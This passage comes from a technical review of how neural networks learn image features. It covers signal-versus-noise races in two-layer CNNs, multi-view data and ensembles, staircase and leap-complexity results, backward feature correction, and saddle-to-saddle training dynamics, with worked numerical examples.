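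Some designs resemble photographs more closely. The digit and line pattern in Shah and colleagues' gradient test imitate real scenes, where objects appear in different places and their surroundings contain similar edges. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on CIFAR-10 backgrounds and tests a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with three alternative cues: a coloured square in one corner, a background that goes with the class, and a colour cast over the whole image. Even a perfect heat map could not locate the colour cast, because it is not confined to any region.

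Qiu and colleagues report that training on the bird photographs went much the same way as training on their lists of numbers, and the results with chest drains show that an easy cue can dominate low layers in real images too. The order in which a network learns its cues may therefore carry over to photographs better than the all-or-nothing reliance seen with digits and vehicles.

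## Mathematical models of networks that learn from image patches

Stacking a digit on a photograph lets an experimenter decide where the class information lies, but a ResNet trained on the resulting images is still too complicated to analyse mathematically. Theorists therefore simplify both the images and the network. They model an image as a list of patches, each a vector of numbers. Some patches carry a signal associated with the class, and the others carry noise. The network usually has only two layers, and theorists can prove which patches such a network comes to rely on. Some of the assumptions behind these proofs determine in advance whether non-discriminative features can be useful.

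### Signal and noise

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, use images with two patches. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch is y·μ, where μ is a fixed vector, so it is μ in one class and −μ in the other. The other patch is a random vector ξ, different in every image and at right angles to μ.

The network has m filters for each class. A filter w responds to a patch x with strength

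σ(⟨w, x⟩) = max(0, ⟨w, x⟩)^q, where q > 2

Here ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product, which is large if the filter and the patch point in the same direction. The network's output is the sum of the responses of the +1 filters to both patches, minus the same sum for the −1 filters, divided by m. Training changes the filters but not these signs.

The output is a sum over patches, and each patch's contribution equals the difference between the two classes' CAMs at that patch. A theorem about the filters is therefore also about which region is discriminative.

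Gradient descent can only add multiples of the signal μ and of the training images' noise patches to a filter, and the network can fit its training images with either. A network that learns the signal will also classify new images correctly, but one that memorises the noise identifies each training image by its noise patch and will do little better than chance on new images. For example, it might identify a photograph of a cat by a stain on the wall, and a heat map of that photograph would then highlight the wall.

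Which of the two happens depends on a race. Let u be a filter's alignment with the signal and v its alignment with the noise patch of one training image. While the loss is still high, and leaving out constant factors,

du/dt = ‖μ‖² · u^(q−1) and dv/dt = (1/n) · ‖ξ‖² · v^(q−1)

The factor 1/n appears because each noise patch occurs in only one of the n training images, and the signal occurs in all of them. Both alignments start at tiny values, proportional to the lengths of μ and ξ respectively. Solving the equations shows that memorising the noise takes n · (‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q times as long as learning the signal.

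With q = 3 and 1,000 training images, the network learns the signal and memorises the noise at the same speed if the signal is a tenth as long as the noise. It learns the signal eight times as fast as it memorises the noise if the signal is a fifth as long, and an eighth as fast if the signal is a twentieth as long.

Cao and colleagues prove that this ratio determines the outcome, up to logarithmic factors. When it is large enough, the network learns the signal, memorises almost nothing, and can reduce its test loss to any level above a tiny threshold. The training loss still falls towards zero when the ratio is small enough, but the test loss does not.

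The theorems assume small random starting weights, a small learning rate, updates computed from all the images at once, and patches with very many dimensions. For q = 3, the number of dimensions must exceed roughly m⁴n⁴. With ten filters per class (m = 10) and 1,000 images (n = 1,000), that is 10¹⁶, whereas an entire colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has only about 150,000 values. The high dimension keeps the noise patches of different images nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can memorise each one separately. Because real photographs are so far from this condition, the theorems are more useful for explaining the competition than for predicting its outcome on them.

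*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) extends the model to many classes and ordinary ReLU, and lets the noise vary differently for each class. For example, backgrounds might vary mostly in colour for ships and mostly in texture for cats. The "noise" patch then carries some evidence about the class, as a spurious cue does.

### One of several sufficient parts

A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, any of which may be enough to recognise it. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call such data multi-view and analyse how many of the parts a network learns.

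The simplest example has two classes with two parts each. Both parts are visible in 80 per cent of a class's images, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in the other 10 per cent. The images also contain a faint trace of the other class, as when a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

The network quickly learns one part per class, which is present in 90 per cent of the images. Once the network classifies these images with a wide margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. It then fits the remaining 10 per cent by memorising their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but test accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

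In the formal version, each of k classes has two parts. All the parts are at right angles to one another and are spread over k² patches. The activation function grows like z⁴ near zero and is linear for larger z. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that gradient descent starts from random weights and that k is sufficiently large. If a small share of images clearly show only one part, a single network misclassifies about half of those images. The starting weights largely determine which part of each class a network learns, so separately trained networks learn different parts. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that averaging the outputs of enough such networks removes nearly all of these errors.

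Their experiments with real networks fit this account. On CIFAR-100, single ResNet-34s had an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, and averaging the outputs of ten gave 76.9 per cent. Training the sum of ten networks as one large network gave only 68.9 per cent, so the benefit doesn't come from size. A single ResNet-34 trained to imitate the ten reached 73.7 per cent, which suggests that training on the labels alone leaves usable features unlearned.

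They also show heat maps from ten ResNet-34s that highlight different parts of the same cars. These are the most direct evidence about regions, but there are only a few of them. In a larger test, they trained networks on the output of a frozen layer with 320 channels, and then on only an eighth of those channels. For a wide ResNet-28, the accuracy of single networks fell from 80.8 to 79.0 per cent, while the accuracy of the averaged networks rose from 83.1 to 83.5 per cent. The channels are evidently redundant, though two channels may describe the same wheel rather than different parts of the car.

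*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the multi-view account as a hypothesis about natural image collections. This is fair because the theorems assume that images have several parts that are each enough to identify the class, and they can't show that photographs do.

### The race between wheel and headlight

One part gets so far ahead because of the power in the growth equation. With q = 3, alignment grows in proportion to its own square. Suppose that du/dt = 0.1u² for both parts of a car, and that one filter starts with an alignment of 0.10 with the wheel while another starts at 0.08 with the headlight. The last column gives the headlight's value on a heat map scaled to a maximum of 1. It compares the filters' responses, which are the cubes of the alignments.

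| Step | Wheel | Headlight | Headlight on the scaled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

In the solution, 1/u falls by 0.1 per step for both parts. Over 90 steps, it falls from 10 to 1 for the wheel and from 12.5 to 3.5 for the headlight. At the same rate, the headlight would need only 25 more steps for 1/u to reach 1.

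Once a visible wheel is enough for the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient from images with wheels has shrunk to a thousandth. Learning that would have taken 25 steps then takes 25,000 or more, and may never happen.

Images of cars with hidden wheels still produce a strong gradient, so whether the network learns the headlight depends on how many of these images there are. If there are only a few, the network can memorise them faster than it learns what they have in common. Allen-Zhu and Li's main example has only about k^0.2 such images per class, where k is the number of classes, which gives two to three per class for 100 classes. With many more, the network should learn the headlight before it memorises the images, because it learns a signal faster when many images share it.

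The outcome also depends on the activation function. With ReLU in this two-layer model, both alignments would grow at a constant rate, and the headlight would be at 0.98 when the wheel reached 1.0. With q = 2, the wheel's lead would stay at 25 per cent. Real networks mostly use ReLU or something close to it, but adding depth can have a similar effect to using a steeper activation. In the linear networks that Kleinman and colleagues used to study critical periods, each added layer brought a pathway's growth rate closer to being proportional to the square of its strength.

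### Comparison with real heat maps

On the scaled map in the table, the hot area narrows to the wheel, even though the raw response to the headlight grows about 45-fold. The model gives a reason to expect scaled maps to narrow during training even if the network keeps using both parts.

Real maps follow this pattern only loosely. Shaharabany and Wolf's map narrowed while their classifier stayed fixed, so a race inside the classifier can't have caused the narrowing. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, the hot area moved from one part to another, whereas in the model the part that leads at the start leads throughout. This may be because each update in the model averages over all images, while Jiang and colleagues used five images at a time. A batch of cars with hidden wheels would briefly shift learning towards the headlights.

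### Patches that carry no information alone

In all the models so far, each useful patch by itself favours a class. A network trained on such images doesn't need non-discriminative features, so these theorems can't show whether real networks do.

This is needed when the class depends on a combination of patches, as with the red and blue dots. In the patch model, two patches, z₁ and z₂, each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the class is their product. Either patch alone predicts the class with 50 per cent accuracy, and the two together predict it with 100 per cent accuracy.

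A network that adds up separate scores for the patches, g(z₁) and h(z₂), can't solve this task, whatever its weights. The total must be positive for the images (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which belong to class +1, and negative for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which belong to class −1. But the two totals in each class add up to the same number, g(+1) + g(−1) + h(+1) + h(−1), which would have to be both positive and negative.

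If each filter in a network covers only one patch, the network needs another layer that combines the patches in some way other than adding their scores. Such a network cannot classify the images without non-discriminative features.

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) analyses the exception, filters that cover both values at once. The signal patch is u or −u in one class and v or −v in the other, where u = a + b and v = a − b. The sign of a or b alone is therefore not enough to predict the class. Under the paper's conditions, a filter of the first class that starts slightly aligned with u or −u becomes more aligned with that same vector throughout training, while its alignment with v hardly increases. These filters learn the discriminative combination directly, without first detecting a or b separately.

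Also, each patch is strictly useless on its own only if z₁ and z₂ are each +1 in exactly 50 per cent of images. If each is +1 in 60 per cent of images, the class equals z₁ in 60 per cent of images, and each patch becomes weak evidence of the class. Few parts of real photographs are likely to be as evenly balanced between classes as the model requires.

### Staircases

Gradient descent may not learn a product even if the network can represent it. At the start of training, neither z₁ nor z₂ correlates with the class, so nothing pushes a unit towards either of them. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, showed that staircase targets, the kind Qiu and colleagues later used in their experiments, avoid this problem.

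Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on the same three inputs, hidden among d inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random:

- the product z₁z₂z₃
- the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

A unit in the first layer has small weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on these inputs. The table gives the main term in the training update to each weight while the network's output is still near zero. These terms are for a smooth activation function whose first three derivatives at zero are 1.

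| Push on | Product | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₂u₃ | 1 |
| u₂ | u₁u₃ | u₁ |
| u₃ | u₁u₂ | u₁u₂ |

For the product, the push on each weight is the product of the other two weights. If all three weights are 0.01, each push is only 0.0001, and if all three are zero, they never change. For the staircase, u₁ starts growing immediately because z₁ correlates with the target. Once u₁ is sizeable, it creates a push on u₂, and u₁ and u₂ together create a push on u₃.

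The second step works because of the term z₁z₂. The push on u₂ is the average of z₁ · σ′(u₁z₁), where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. This average is zero when u₁ is zero, because the slope is then the same for both values of z₁. When u₁ is positive, the slope is greater at z₁ = +1, so the average is positive.

The intermediate terms are weakly discriminative. If the class were the sign of the staircase, z₁ alone would predict it with 75 per cent accuracy, as would the product z₁z₂, but z₂ or z₃ alone would be right only half of the time. The network learns z₂ and z₃ only by adding each one to a combination that already favours a class. A network whose filters each cover one patch would still have to pass z₂ and z₃ to later layers as non-discriminative features.

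### When the staircase theorem applies

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ does not, because its second term adds two new inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to d.

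The proof applies to a wide two-layer network in which every unit receives all d inputs, so it is not convolutional. The inputs are independent, the loss is the squared error, and each training example is used only once. The target depends on P of the inputs, and P stays fixed as d grows. The condition is only "nearly" sufficient because there are exceptions such as z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, whose symmetry keeps the network from separating the two halves. For the general case, the proof also uses the activation function (1 + x)^L with L = 2^(8P), so the exponent is almost 17 million when P = 3. Plain staircases need only a smooth activation function with suitable derivatives at zero.

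The independence assumption is the least realistic one for images, because neighbouring patches are usually similar. This similarity may make learning easier. Abbe and colleagues mention work on learning products in which changing the input distribution makes the inputs correlate with the target.

### The cost of a missing step

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) study what happens when a step is missing. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new inputs the network must take in at once if the target's terms come in the best possible order. They conjecture that training takes about d steps for a leap of 1 and about d^(leap − 1) steps for larger leaps. The table applies this to d = 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

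| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |

Combining two non-discriminative inputs therefore hardly slows learning, but each further input that the network has to combine at the same time multiplies the learning time by d. In the bottom row, the target also correlates with the product of the first two inputs, and this one stepping stone makes learning 10,000 times as fast as in the row above. So networks can learn complex features without discriminative stepping stones, but the learning time soon becomes prohibitive as the number of inputs to combine grows.

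Abbe and colleagues prove the conjecture only for a narrower case. The inputs are normally distributed, the network has two layers and a smooth activation function, the layers are trained one after the other with modified gradient steps, and the target belongs to a restricted family. Simulations with ordinary training support the more general statement. In one, the target had terms with one, five, nine and fourteen factors, and the network learned them in that order, with the loss staying almost flat between one term and the next.

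*Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares transformers with fully connected networks on such products, cites work showing that a network gradually amplifies the relevant inputs long before the loss drops. Sudden success in a late epoch may therefore follow a long build-up that doesn't show in the loss or the accuracy. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which transformers were so biased toward simple functions that they failed to learn the target from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

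### High layers that correct low ones

Allen-Zhu and Li argue in *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) that when all layers train together, training the high layers improves the features in the low ones. In a staircase, by contrast, learning seems to go only from simple features to complex ones.

For example, suppose the target is a + 0.1b, where a is a simple feature that a low layer can compute and b is a complex one that needs a higher layer. Another simple feature, c, is not part of the target but has a correlation of 0.5 with b and none with a. All three have the same variance. A low layer trained alone can't compute b, so it uses c as a substitute, and the best fit is a + 0.05c. Once a higher layer supplies b, the best weight on c is zero, and gradient descent removes c from the low layer's output if that layer is still learning.

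The error was small because b contributes only a tenth as much as a. If b contributed as much as a, the weight on c would be 0.5, and the higher layer would have to learn b from badly contaminated input. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this by assuming an information gap, meaning that each level of complexity in the target contributes much less than the level below it. They prove that under this condition the correction changes the low layers only slightly. They also cite experiments in which networks failed to learn a hierarchical target once the gap was gone, even though another network of the same type had generated the labels. The theory uses quadratic activation functions, which few practical networks have.

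*Backward Feature Correction* reports that the corrections in real networks are small but must pass through many layers on some popular datasets. This offers another reason greedy layer-wise training can lose accuracy. A frozen low layer keeps the substitute c because higher layers cannot correct it.

The low-level features in this theory are discriminative, since they account for most of the target, and the high-level features refine the result. As with the staircase, the theory explains how weaker evidence for a class leads to better evidence. It doesn't cover a first stage that carries no evidence.

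### From one plateau to the next

The flat stretches in the loss occur because training slows near saddle points. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. Once the weights move away in a direction that lowers the loss, the loss drops quickly until the network approaches another saddle.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose that a large network first behaves during training as if it had one unit, then as if it had two, and so on. The unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional network and an attention head in a transformer.

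Two of their theorems apply to all these architectures. The first is that wherever a small network would stop learning, a larger one has weights that compute the same function and also give a zero gradient. The second is that two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal for the rest of training, so a large network can keep behaving like a small one. Both theorems assume infinitely small training steps.

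Proving that training moves from saddle to saddle is harder. Zhang and colleagues use partly informal arguments to analyse this for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their first-layer weights. In the linear case, the weights grow exponentially along different directions, at rates that depend on how strongly the corresponding features correlate with the target. If the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest correlations are s₁ and s₂, then when the first direction reaches a size of about 1, the second has reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

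With ε = 0.001 and s₂ half of s₁, the second direction has only reached about 0.03, so the network learns the features one at a time. With s₂ at 90 per cent of s₁, it has already reached 0.5, and the stages overlap. A feature that doesn't correlate with the target has a rate of zero and doesn't grow on the first plateau. The first features such a network learns are therefore discriminative.

In the quadratic case, which includes a simplified form of attention, the starting weights determine which unit grows first, as in the wheel and headlight example. Both cases require small starting weights. The same architectures can learn smoothly, without plateaus, if the weights start larger.

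In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) extend part of this analysis to networks with many layers and ordinary ReLU. They study how such a network leaves its first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Along the best escape route, one direction dominates the weights of each high layer. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so it is at least twice as strong in layer 16. They suggest that the network then visits a series of increasingly complex saddles, but their proof covers only the first escape.
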